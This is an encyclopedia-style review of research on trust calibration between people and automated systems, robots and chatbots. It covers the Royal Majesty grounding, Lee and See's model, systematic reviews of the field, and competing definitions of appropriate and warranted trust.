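# Trust calibration in human-AI decision-making: research on decision aids, automation, robots, avatars and chatbots since the early 2010s

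## What trust calibration is and where the idea came from

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how much it deserves their trust. The term also refers to the process of improving that match. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly for people who supervise machinery in cockpits and control rooms, and researchers have since applied it to robots, on-screen characters and chatbots. The aim is accurate trust, so a design that makes people trust a system more can leave them worse off.

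### A ship off course and an alarm ignored

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later the cable to its GPS antenna worked loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from heading and speed without correcting for wind or current, and the autopilot kept steering by those estimates. The crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). On the night of 10 June the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

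The officers had plenty of chances to notice. The receiver showed "DR", for dead reckoning, on a small screen in the chart room, away from the main console. They plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but took the coordinates from that same receiver. The ship had a loud alarm for position errors, which compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Both now drew on the same compass and speed log, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes and assumed it was the buoy without sighting it. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the master he had. He testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

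Lee and See's (2004) review *Trust in Automation*, which gave the field much of its vocabulary, uses the grounding as an example of people trusting automation when they should not. It gives the length of the drift as 24 hours, which is shorter than the investigators' figure. The NTSB listed "overreliance" as a probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's inaction. It also suggested that the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. The NTSB inferred this belief from the officers' actions, though their testimony gives it some support.

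Under-trust leaves fewer accidents to investigate than over-trust does. A control-room operator who remembers that the last few pressure alarms were false may ignore a real one and carry on working. Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms. Gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect, so inaccurate information improved people's responses. Whole workplaces can show the same reluctance. Shoshana Zuboff (1988) described paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

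Calibration concerns the fit between a person's trust and a system's general capability, so a single outcome, good or bad, is weak evidence of it. For example, an operator who ignores a real alarm has not necessarily under-trusted the system. If the alarm is right only one time in twenty, the operator was correct to doubt it, though whether to check anyway depends on how much harm a missed warning would do.

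### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour. A person relies on a system by following its advice or leaving a task to it, whatever the reason. To connect trust with reliance, Lee and See use a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

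Reliance often depends on circumstances as well as trust. Suppose an operator thinks the automatic controller on one of her pumps is poor, but switches it on because a leak elsewhere in the plant needs both her hands. She is relying on the controller without trusting it. Another operator might trust a controller but work by hand because setting it up would take longer than the job. An experimenter who sees people accept more advice therefore cannot tell, from that alone, whether their trust rose or their workload did. Yet *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 publications, reports that most studies do not explicitly separate trust from reliance.

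Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust for a given task. Most studies reduce it to reliability, the share of cases in which the system performs correctly. Over-trust is more trust than the system deserves, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. Researchers still use competing definitions of trust calibration, and *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) calls the concept "heterogeneously defined and measured".

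A trusting temperament is a separate matter. Lee and See report a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. If trusting readily meant trusting too much, the high scorers should have caught fewer. Lee and See suggest that high-trust people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say the idea needs further study.

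### From Muir to misuse and disuse

The idea of calibrating trust in machines goes back to Muir (1987), who proposed a model of trust between humans and machines and applied it to decision aids, which give advice but leave the decision to a person. She drew on a theory from research into close relationships that people first trust a partner for being predictable, then for being dependable, and finally on faith. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) summarise the first stage as requiring an accurate mental model, which lets the user understand and predict what the system will do. When Muir and Moray (1996) tested the sequence, they found instead that faith came first and predictability last. The operators in their study had read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen much of it at work.

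Later authors rely most on experiments by Lee and Moray. Participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice, and could control it by hand or leave parts of it to automatic controllers, which sometimes failed. In the 1992 study, trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually, but not fully, when the automation improved. Lee and See suggest one reason is that an operator who has switched to manual control no longer sees how the controller would have performed. A fault in one controller did not affect trust in similar but independent controllers, so operators were judging individual components rather than only the plant as a whole.

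A time-series analysis put this sluggishness into mathematical form. A first-order differential equation described how trust changed, and the simplest equation of that kind is

dT/dt = (T\* − T) / τ

where T is trust now, T\* is the level at which it would settle given the system's present performance, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly the gap closes. To take invented numbers, let trust stand at 80 when a lasting fault appears that warrants only 40, and let τ be ten minutes. Trust is then still about 55 after ten minutes and 45 after twenty. For all that time the operator over-trusts the machine, even though her trust is moving in the right direction. Lee and Moray's own time-series equation (1994) accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance, which is a good fit, though to one kind of task in a simplified plant.

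The 1994 study also examined self-confidence. Operators who were confident in themselves and doubted the automation tended to work by hand, while those with the opposite attitudes tended to let the automation take over. Two people with identical, perfectly calibrated trust may therefore use a system differently, and correcting someone's view of the machine will not help much if they misjudge their own ability. Lee and See cite a study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) in which participants had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system that was modelled on their own behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did.

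In the same year, a two-page conference paper tested a remedy that designers still use, telling users more about the system. In *Is knowing more really better*, Bauhs and Cooke (1994) studied how people working with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a problem and offers advice, were affected by information about how it was developed. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, report that the information helped users calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. They also report that Bauhs and Cooke defined trust calibration as the relation between user reliance and system reliability. By that definition, better estimates of reliability are worth little unless people act on them.

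Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, then named the two errors. Lee and See explain misuse as relying on automation inappropriately, usually by unknowingly violating an assumption it depends on, and disuse as rejecting what it can do. The Royal Majesty is an example of misuse, and the paper mills are an example of disuse. Both terms describe behaviour. Over-trust may lead to misuse and under-trust to disuse, but misuse can also occur without over-trust, as in the case of the pump operator with the leak.

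### Lee and See's model

By 2004, some findings on trust and reliance seemed to contradict each other, and Lee and See set out to reconcile them in one model. The model starts with the information a person can base trust on, which they divide into categories that Lee and Moray introduced in 1992.

Performance is what the automation does, including its record and its ability at the task. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it, and whether people are using it for that. The officers on the Royal Majesty could judge performance from years of use. They understood process less well, since the NTSB thought they probably did not know about the alarm's blind spot. As for purpose, the GPS receiver was a stand-alone device from the 1980s, but on this ship it fed an autopilot whose makers had not programmed it to check the receiver's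 signal for invalid data. The officers could not see either problem in the system's performance until the cable came loose.

Trust is sturdier when it has several of these bases than when it has only one. Lee and See also use the bases to explain why trust did not develop in the order Muir predicted. The bases are levels of description, and people begin with whichever they learn about first, so someone who has a manual but no experience starts from purpose.

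In Lee and See's account, people form trust partly by reasoning about the information they have. They also judge by category and reputation, as when they trust an engineer they have never met because of the training that engineers undergo, and they respond with feeling when a system confirms or violates their expectations. Lee and See give feeling the greatest weight. Much of their evidence for this comes from gambling tasks and from trust between people, and they warn that machines, unlike people, have no intentions of their own and are not aware of whether anyone trusts them. Some of the evidence does come from displays. Yeh and Wickens (2001) studied systems that point out targets and found that more realistic images raised both trust and reliance on the cues, which suggests that trust may not always follow capability.

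In the model, trust affects reliance, reliance affects how much of the system a person sees, and what they see affects trust. Because of this loop, two operators who start out almost alike can end up with one using the automation constantly and the other never using it. The loop may also help explain why Lee and See found no single level of reliability below which trust drops sharply. Estimates of that level ranged from 90% down to 60%, depending on the system and the setting. Small faults with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than large constant faults, which operators could compensate for.

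In this model, how well trust fits a system has several aspects, which are easier to tell apart with numbers. Trust here means the percentage of outputs that a person expects to be correct. This is a simplification, because trust is an attitude and involves more than a prediction.

Calibration in the narrow sense is how closely a user's trust in a system matches the system's capability. If a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a user who expects 90 is well calibrated, one who expects 99 over-trusts it and one who expects 60 under-trusts it.

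Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. Imagine three users who each work with three aids:

| User's expectation | Aid right 60% of the time | Aid right 75% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well calibrated, good resolution | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Right on average, poor resolution | 74 | 75 | 76 |
| Under-trust, good resolution | 40 | 55 | 70 |

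The user in the middle row expects 75 on average, which matches the average capability of the aids. In a study that looked only at averages, he would appear well calibrated, although he barely distinguishes the best aid from the worst. The bottom-row user's expectations are 20 points too low for every aid, but this user would always pick the right one.

Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. Say a navigation system plans routes correctly 98% of the time and detects hazards correctly 70% of the time. A driver who expects 84% from both is right on average but under-trusts the route planner by 14 points and over-trusts the hazard detector by 14. This driver's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity. They also describe temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in the system's reliability over time.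 If a system is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 65% in fog, and one day in five is foggy, its overall reliability is 89%. A driver who expects 89% every day is 6 points too wary in clear weather and 24 points too trusting in fog, when it matters most. More recently, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that appropriate reliance on AI recommendations requires people to recalibrate as a system's performance fluctuates.

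Lee and See's practical advice begins with "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust". They recommend showing users a system's past performance and how it varies with the situation, revealing intermediate results, and training people on expected reliability. They also suggest that very capable automation may need algorithms that its operators can't understand, and that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes do better overall because people would know when to rely on it. They offer this as a question for research and give no example where it holds.

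### Accepting advice, handing over control, conversing

Research on trust calibration now covers five broad kinds of system. A decision aid, such as software that marks suspect items in a baggage scan, gives advice that the user accepts or rejects. An automated system, such as an autopilot or a self-driving car, carries out a task itself, so the user has to hand over control and usually keep watch. A robot acts physically, often in the same room as people, who have to leave physical work to it or let it guide them. An avatar is a human-like figure on a screen or in a virtual world that the user talks to, often to get advice. A chatbot converses in ordinary language, and the user has to word a request and judge the reply.

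Lee and See warned in 2004 that people may attribute human characteristics to a computer designed as a conversational partner, and so form false expectations of what it can do.

The older contrast is between advice and delegation. Wischnewski and colleagues, who call the advisory role "cooperation", argue that advice should require less trust because users keep their autonomy and depend less on the system. People can also keep watching an aid whose advice they reject, and may find out that it was right, whereas they learn nothing more about a pump controller after someone switches it off. Under-trust should therefore be easier to correct when the system only advises, if users check how its advice turned out.

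Cooperation can also turn into delegation without anyone deciding that it should. Wischnewski and colleagues note that this happens when the user becomes passive. The officers on the Royal Majesty had deliberately handed the steering to the autopilot, but they were supposed to use the electronic map only for information and to check it against buoys, lights and a second receiver. By the last evening they had come to rely on the map, and the NTSB described them as "sailing the map display".

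## How the literature grew: evidence from publication counts and reviews

Research on trust in AI grew slowly until the late 2010s and then fast. For *Twenty-four years of empirical research on trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) searched Google Scholar for "trust in AI" as a quick first measure and got 157 results for all years up to 2017, 1,140 for 2018 to 2020 and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023. Those numbers probably exaggerate the growth, because the search misses researchers who studied autopilots in the 1990s and wrote about trust in automation, and it picks up any recent paper that uses the phrase in passing.

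### How search terms shape a review

In a systematic review, researchers run a fixed search of named databases, discard papers according to stated rules, often with two people judging each one, and report how many remain after each step. Other researchers can repeat this process, unlike an expert's selection of papers, but the result depends heavily on the search terms. Knickrehm and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Benk and colleagues, searched abstracts for "trust" and "artificial intelligence" and collected 3,356 articles. Mehrotra and colleagues searched for narrower terms, such as "appropriate trust", "trust calibration" and "over-trust", and ended up with 65.

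On 15 June 2022, Mehrotra and colleagues searched Scopus and the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery for work in English from 2012 onwards. The search returned 1,697 records, of which 169 remained after a first screening and 65 after a closer reading. To be included, a paper had to define appropriate trust or a related concept, at least implicitly, and connect it to something measurable. Some of the excluded records may have come from the search term "over trust", which also matches phrases such as "a dispute over trust". The figures are the same in the 2023 preprint and the version published in 2024.

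Wischnewski and colleagues used stricter inclusion criteria. A paper had to measure trust, specify what the system could do, and compare the two. A study that showed only that an explanation raised trust did not qualify, because whether trust should have risen depends on how good the system was. They also excluded theory and interview studies. Even so, they kept 96 papers, about 50% more than Mehrotra and colleagues.

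The review with the stricter rule collected more papers because its search was wider in other ways. The search had no start date, and the oldest paper it found is from 1992. It also covered Google Scholar and included the term "trust repair", which brings in studies of what a system should do after a mistake. The reviewers then followed up references in the papers they found. Mehrotra and colleagues included 65 papers, some of which only propose a model or framework, and counted 46 user studies.

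*Two Decades of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, a 2023 preprint by Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, examines how researchers study people's trust in AI, whether calibrated or not. It covers 2000 to 2021, and the published version continues to 2023. Their search combined "trust" with words for AI systems and words for measurement, such as "experiment" and "questionnaire". They deliberately left out automated machinery and excluded studies that measured only reliance. An experiment that records how often people follow a program's advice, without calling this trust, is therefore missing even if it bears directly on calibration.

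| Review | Period searched | What a paper had to contain | Papers kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 2012 to June 2022 | A definition of appropriate trust or a related concept, and something measurable | 65 of 1,697 |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | Up to November 2022 | Trust matched against a known system capability | 96 of more than 1,000 |
| Benk and colleagues, preprint | 2000 to 2021 | A measure of people's trust in AI | 538 of 7,403 |
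| Benk and colleagues, published version | 2000 to 2023 | A measure of people's trust in AI | 1,156 of 15,144 |

### Growth, venues and disciplines

In the larger Benk corpus, the number of articles rose steadily from 2011 to 2018 and jumped in 2021. Growth slowed in 2022 and 2023, but output stayed high, since the corpus more than doubled when those two years were added. Changes in how articles were selected may explain part of that increase. The preprint's ten most-cited articles include one on robot gender by Siegel and colleagues (2009), with 274 citations. That article is missing from the later list, where the lowest count is 254, so the larger corpus can't simply be the preprint's corpus plus two more years.

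Interest in calibration also grew. Mehrotra and colleagues charted Scopus records from 1987 onward that mention appropriate, calibrated, over- or under-trust, and describe a drastic rise between 2012 and 2022. These raw counts don't adjust for the growth of scientific publishing as a whole over the same decade. AI research also grew faster than most fields, so calibration's share of research may have risen less than the counts suggest.

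The 65 papers are spread over many venues. Eight appeared in Human Factors and Ergonomics Society publications and eight at HRI, the main conference on human-robot interaction. Four came from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, and four from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Mehrotra and colleagues report that these sources account for 47.3% of the papers, but 24 of 65 is 37%. The higher figure may cover all six venues in their chart.

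Technical fields produce most of the wider literature. In Benk and colleagues' table of disciplines, computer science, engineering, robotics and the two interaction fields account for 53% of articles. (In the text, they give 57.8% for technology-focused fields, which seems to be left over from the preprint.) Psychology and cognitive science account for 7.5%, and healthcare for 6.0%.

Just over 80% of the articles come from the Global North, and about 56% from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone. This is especially a problem for calibration because people's starting levels of trust seem to differ between countries. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research in which people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trusted AI more than people in Finland and Japan. A warning that corrects over-trust in one country might deepen under-trust in another.

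### What researchers test, and on whom

Military and transport settings dominate the calibration papers. Mehrotra and colleagues list 18 military papers and 15 transport papers, including 14 on automated driving. They suggest that researchers choose these settings because mistakes there have such serious consequences.

Wischnewski and colleagues found only two medical papers, one on diagnosis and one on a triage robot, although the same reasoning would lead us to expect more. Mehrotra and colleagues list nine under healthcare, four of them without an experiment. Labels explain a little of the difference, since the nine include a meal-design task and Wischnewski and colleagues filed meal preparation under "others". The matching rule explains more, because it led Wischnewski and colleagues to exclude various health papers that tried to raise users' trust whatever the system's ability. They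 speculate that researchers concentrate on persuading people in healthcare because those people generally under-trust automated systems. The published Benk corpus has 69 articles from healthcare and medicine, so there is no general shortage of research on trust in medical AI, but few of the studies seem to have checked whether the system deserved the trust.

About 52% of the papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed try to improve calibration through transparency, which means telling users what a system can do, how it works or how certain its outputs are. Sixteen papers use explanations, and 12 use confidence scores, which state how likely a particular output is to be correct. Another 21% try to change the user's thinking or perception, for instance by training people, making them pause before they accept advice, or giving the system a more human appearance. About 14% try to detect over-trust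 and under-trust, or study distrust. These shares measure only how common each approach is, and the reviewers call the results mixed. They also note that under-trust gets less attention than over-trust, though a remedy for one can easily cause the other.

Most participants were not experts in the task. The 96 papers in the stricter review report 40 online studies and 61 laboratory studies. The online studies averaged 232 participants, nearly all recruited through paid crowdsourcing panels such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The laboratory studies averaged 72 participants but ranged from 8 to 865, so a few large studies raise the average and a typical one was probably smaller. Of the laboratory studies, 29 reported recruiting students and only eight reported recruiting experts. Some had students screen baggage for dangerous objects.

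Wischnewski and colleagues consider this a problem, because experts react differently to automated systems. They also cite Doshi-Velez and Kim, who argue that lay people can stand in for experts who are hard to recruit. That argument is reasonable for habits most people share, such as accepting whatever a screen suggests when tired, but weaker where only experts know enough to spot the system's mistakes. If a student accepts a wrong diagnosis, for example, a radiologist might still reject it.

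None of the review's 96 papers reports a field study. The review attributes this to the effort involved, but its own rules also make such studies hard to find. In a working hospital or control room, researchers can't set a system's reliability and often don't know it. The review also excluded interviews, which are a common way to study people at work. Mehrotra and colleagues allowed interviews but found only three studies that relied on interviews, design sessions or think-aloud sessions.

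Risk was mostly artificial in the 46 user studies. Points that participants could win or lose simulated it in 45.7% of them, and bonus payments in 21.7%. Participants did something hazardous in only one study, where they took apart vehicle batteries for recycling. If trust requires that a person could lose something, it is unclear how much trust participants need when only a few points are at stake.

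### What researchers cite and what they leave out

Citation analysis uses the reference lists of a set of papers to identify the earlier works that shaped them. In the published Benk corpus, 299 of the 1,156 articles cite Lee and See's 2004 review, more than cite any other work. The next most cited are a 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots by Hancock and colleagues (190 articles) and a 1995 model of trust within organisations (168). Research on trust in AI still draws on older work about automation, even though Benk and colleagues left the word "automation" out of their search terms.

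Citation counts can also be misleading. The most-cited article in the corpus, with 9,120 citations, is a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues that introduced LIME, a method for explaining a machine-learning model's individual predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants whether they would trust a prediction but never defined trust. Most people who cite the paper are presumably interested in the method. Only one of the ten most-cited articles, by Zhang and colleagues (2020), has trust calibration in its title.

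For the preprint, Benk and colleagues read the 80 most-cited articles, chosen discipline by discipline, and concluded that the field remains exploratory. Nearly half (37) applied no theoretical model, and 72 were based on a single study. Only three derived hypotheses about trust from the influential works that many of them cite. Many measured trust as one item on a long questionnaire, alongside usefulness and ease of use. Highly cited articles are not a random sample, and some came from consumer research on whether people would buy or use a product. But later researchers copy these articles, so the habit of measuring trust without a theory is likely to spread.

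Bruno Miranda Henrique and Eugene Santos Jr. (2024), at Dartmouth College, used another technique, main path analysis, which traces how a field developed. The analyst arranges papers by date and draws an arrow from each paper to every later one that cites it. In a common version, the analyst then counts how many complete chains from the oldest papers to the newest include each arrow, and follows the arrows with the highest counts. Suppose paper C cites two early papers, A and B, paper D cites C, and two recent papers, E and F, cite D. The arrow from C to D lies on four chains and the arrow from A to C on only two, so C is central to this small field even though only one paper cites it.

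Santos said in a university news article, *In AI We Trust?* (Mayor, 2024), that his main finding was that "nobody was talking about dynamic trust calibration in AI". He meant a process in which the person and the system both keep adjusting, so that the system also estimates how far to trust its user.

This claim would be too strong if it were only about human trust. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 63% of user studies measured trust more than once, and they describe Guo and Yang's work modeling how a person's trust in a robot changes over time. The gap on the machine's side is more plausible. Some systems in their review monitor users for signs of over-reliance, but that is different from judging whether the user is right. A subject's absence from a main path analysis is also weak evidence that nobody has written about it, because the method is designed to leave out most papers.

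### Whether newer systems replaced older ones

Mehrotra and colleagues describe a progression from automated machines to decision aids, avatars, robots and finally AI teammates. The dates fit this order only loosely. Muir proposed her model of trust in decision aids in 1987, five years before Lee and Moray reported on their pasteurisation plant, so the literature included decision aids from the start. Freedy and colleagues published measures of trust in robots in 2007, and work on trust began to appear at the HRI conference the following year.

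Research on avatars is harder to date. In 2011 Bainbridge and colleagues compared robots in the same room with agents shown on video. Glikson and Woolley (2020) reviewed 150 articles from 1999 to 2019 and sorted AI into robots, virtual agents and "embedded" AI, which works inside other software or devices where users can't see it. They argued that a system's form and capabilities both affect how trust develops, and called for studies of long-term use. By 2020, virtual agents were an established category beside robots, but these reviews don't show that avatars were studied first.

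Among the most-cited papers, the first on self-driving cars was a simulator study by Waytz and colleagues (2014), and the first on chatbots was a study of healthcare chatbots by Nadarzynski and colleagues (2019).

Researchers mostly kept studying the older kinds of system. Automated driving, in which a person supervises a machine much as operators did in the 1990s, was among the most common tasks in the calibration papers from 2012 to 2022. Benk and colleagues report in the preprint that robots remained prevalent throughout. Articles from HRI and RO-MAN, another robotics conference, rose from 85 in the preprint to 123 in the published version, but their share of the corpus fell from 16% to 11% because other topics grew faster.

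Recommender and expert systems came closest to being replaced as research topics. The preprint shows that publications on them declined while work on algorithmic decision-making and explanations increased. But an expert system from 1994 and a machine-learning model from 2020 can both serve as decision aids, and researchers kept studying how people use such aids as the technology inside them changed.

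### After ChatGPT

The two main reviews of trust calibration contain nothing about how people use ChatGPT because their searches ended before OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Wischnewski and colleagues ran their last search eight days before the release, and Mehrotra and colleagues ran theirs five months before it.

Reviews published since then do not cover much later research. The Benk corpus ends in 2023. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) kept 45 of 1,283 articles, all published before December 2023. It accepted only journal articles that measured trust with multi-item questionnaires, which excludes the conference papers where much computing research appears. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of Trust in Conversational Agents*, Aksoy and Bush analysed 955 studies from the past fifteen years. They give the spread of tools like ChatGPT as a reason for reviewing the field,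 but their count includes many studies of older, scripted chatbots.

Citation counts suggest that attention had begun to move away from robots. Five of the ten most-cited articles in the Benk preprint, as of June 2022, were about robots. On the later list, as of May 2023, only one was, and two were about chatbots. Part of that change must come from selection, as the missing article on robot gender shows. Both chatbot articles were also written before ChatGPT existed. The search may have missed some chatbot research, because its terms did not include "chatbot", "conversational agent" or "language model".

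Chatbots built on language models are also awkward to study under the rule Wischnewski and colleagues applied. An experimenter can prepare 100 baggage scans and make the aid right on 80 of them, so every participant faces a system of known reliability. A chatbot that answers whatever people ask has no single reliability, since it may be excellent on one person's questions and poor on another's. To judge whether trust in it is calibrated, researchers have to fix the questions in advance or check each answer afterwards.

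## Theories of what makes trust appropriate

Researchers who study trust calibration agree that trust should fit the system, but they disagree about what a good fit is. Some require only that the level of trust be right. Others also consider where the trust came from, or look at which advice the user follows.

The disagreement is clearest when someone's trust is right by luck. For example, Anna uses a phone app that suggests diagnoses for her symptoms. She expects it to be right 90% of the time, and it is. But she has never checked a diagnosis or seen accuracy figures, and she trusts the app only because it looks polished.

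### Trust that matches the system

Mehrotra and colleagues define trust as appropriate when the trustworthiness a person sees in a system equals its actual trustworthiness. By this definition, Anna's trust is appropriate. They accept that trust can be appropriate without clear evidence, and give the example of a shopper who trusts an online shop because of its attractive design. But they don't mention whether the shop is trustworthy, and by their definition the shopper's trust is appropriate only if the shop is as trustworthy as the shopper thinks.

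They needed a definition because the papers they reviewed used many terms, often interchangeably. "Calibrated trust" appeared in 16 papers, "appropriate reliance" in eight and "warranted trust" in six. To sort these terms, they borrowed the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between beliefs, intentions and actions. They class appropriate, calibrated and warranted trust as beliefs about the system. They class well-placed and responsible trust as intentions that suit the system's trustworthiness, and justified trust as behaviour that suits it.

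A person can get one of these right and another wrong. Anna might correctly believe the app is right nine times out of ten, decide to see a doctor about her chest pain anyway, and then never go.

Researchers' definitions often don't fit this mapping. One paper in the review defines justified trust as the ability to predict a model's output, which is a kind of understanding. Another defines appropriate trust as the share of tasks in which people used correct predictions and ignored wrong ones, which is behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues also use "calibrated trust" more narrowly than most researchers, to mean trust that has become appropriate through correction over repeated use. Anna's trust has not been corrected, so in their terms it is appropriate but not calibrated.

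Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, assess whether trust matches trustworthiness for a particular user in a particular situation. They call a system trustworthy in a situation if it meets the user's requirements there. Anna's app may be good enough for deciding whether to see a doctor but not nearly good enough for deciding whether to operate. They consider trust in a whole system calibrated only if it is calibrated for every user in every situation, a standard that probably no widely used product meets.

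### Trust with the right cause

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, would call Anna's trust unwarranted. They define trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. They discuss a similar user, who trusts a model because of its interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together because a large budget can pay for both, but neither produces the other. If the accuracy of Anna's app were halved and its design stayed the same, she would still expect 90%. Her trust does her no harm while the app stays good, but it could harm her if an update made the app worse.

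Jacovi and colleagues treat warranted trust as equivalent to calibrated trust, but warranted trust can be badly calibrated. Suppose that Ben compares the app's suggestions with his doctor's. He expects the app to be right 70% of the time when it is actually right 90% of the time, and 40% of the time when it is actually right 60% of the time. His trust is warranted because it comes from the app's performance and changes with it, yet he under-trusts the app by 20 points in both cases. In Lee and See's terms, he has good resolution but poor calibration. The definition also requires only that trust would change, so taken literally it would cover a user who trusted a system more as it got worse.

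Warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its record. Jacovi and colleagues compare these to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies and trusting one with a long history of correct diagnoses. Trust based on reasoning requires the user to have some idea of what good reasoning looks like, so a lay user can't gain it on an expert task, however simple the model is. Trust based on a record depends on the quality of the evaluation, which may consist of an expert's opinion, results from real use or a set of test cases.

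Their definition is harder to apply when someone else did the evaluation. If Anna trusted the app because a hospital had tested it, and the hospital would have rejected a bad one, her trust would depend on the app's quality. But if the app broke the day after the test, her trust would stay the same until somebody tested it again. Her trust seems warranted if one imagines the app getting worse before the test, but not after it.

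For Jacovi and colleagues, trust always concerns a contract, meaning something the user expects the system to do or refrain from doing, whether or not it is written down. A system is trustworthy for that contract if it can keep it. Anna's app might keep a contract for accuracy but break one for privacy. Like Lee and See, Jacovi and colleagues think trust requires risk.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that, even when the contract is only that a model be accurate, trusting it means having access to the patterns that separate its correct outputs from its wrong ones. They describe a credit-scoring model that performs no better than chance overall but is more accurate for some groups than others. With numbers invented here for illustration, the model might be right for 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, in groups of equal size. A loan officer who knows only that the model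 is right half the time has no use for it, but one who also knows the pattern can trust it for salaried applicants.

### Telling right advice from wrong

Appropriate reliance concerns individual pieces of advice. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes it as taking correct advice into account and disregarding wrong advice. Anna's trust matches the app's reliability exactly, but if she accepts all of its next 100 suggestions and 90 are right, she accepts ten wrong diagnoses.

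Trusting the app less would not help her by itself. If she rejected ten suggestions at random, on average nine would be right and one wrong. Visser and colleagues argue more generally that a lower willingness to rely reduces both good and bad reliance, and that the user instead needs a way to recognise reasons not to rely.

Visser and colleagues suggest that distrust may supply it, if distrust is a separate attitude and not just a lack of trust. They draw on Lewicki and colleagues (1998), who studied trust in organisations and described low trust as an absence of hope and confidence, and high distrust as vigilance and scepticism. On this view, a person can have both high trust and high distrust, as when Anna is glad to have the app but reads every diagnosis with suspicion. Visser and colleagues acknowledge that few researchers have tested this idea and that much of the work on it repeats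 common-sense assumptions.

Appropriate reliance may also be too demanding a standard for users. If nothing on the screen or in her own knowledge helps Anna tell the ten wrong diagnoses from the correct ones, accepting all 100 may be her most sensible choice. Her mistakes would then be due more to the information she had than to her judgement.

### How people come to trust a system

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments from 101 papers and sorted the factors that affect trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, mood and the risks a person sees in the task. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the particular system before using it and what they learn by using it.

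Two people with identical experience of an app may trust it to different degrees, in which case at least one of them is miscalibrated. Differences between countries can be large. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) cite a review in which average trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. They warn that such gaps may partly reflect who took part and how people in each country use rating scales.

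Hoff and Bashir's layers mainly organise influences on trust. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, explain how someone like Anna goes wrong. Users can't see trustworthiness directly, so they judge it from cues, including the system's outputs, information such as accuracy figures and explanations, and the interface. People with the knowledge and motivation examine the cues carefully, and others use rules of thumb. Liao and Sundar cite B. J. Fogg's survey of 2,500 people, who mentioned "design look" more often than any other cue when judging websites.

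Liao and Sundar give the example of an imaginary symptom checker for patients and their doctors. A doctor can check the app's explanation of a diagnosis against medical knowledge, but a patient may assume that an app that explains itself must be good. The same explanation could therefore improve the doctor's calibration and worsen the patient's. They call a cue warranted if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects something that makes the system trustworthy, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust. A sleek design fails the second condition. They suggest making it less prominent while users form first impressions, or reminding users that it comes from a template.

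To discourage deception, Liao and Sundar also recommend cues that are expensive to produce, such as certification by an established review board. The idea comes from signalling theory in biology, where a signal is reliable if animals of lower quality can't produce it. But Liao and Sundar count any investment by the developer as an expense, including a polished interface, which a company with a bad model and a large budget can afford. A signal is reliable when it costs more to fake than to earn, as certification does if the reviewers are strict.

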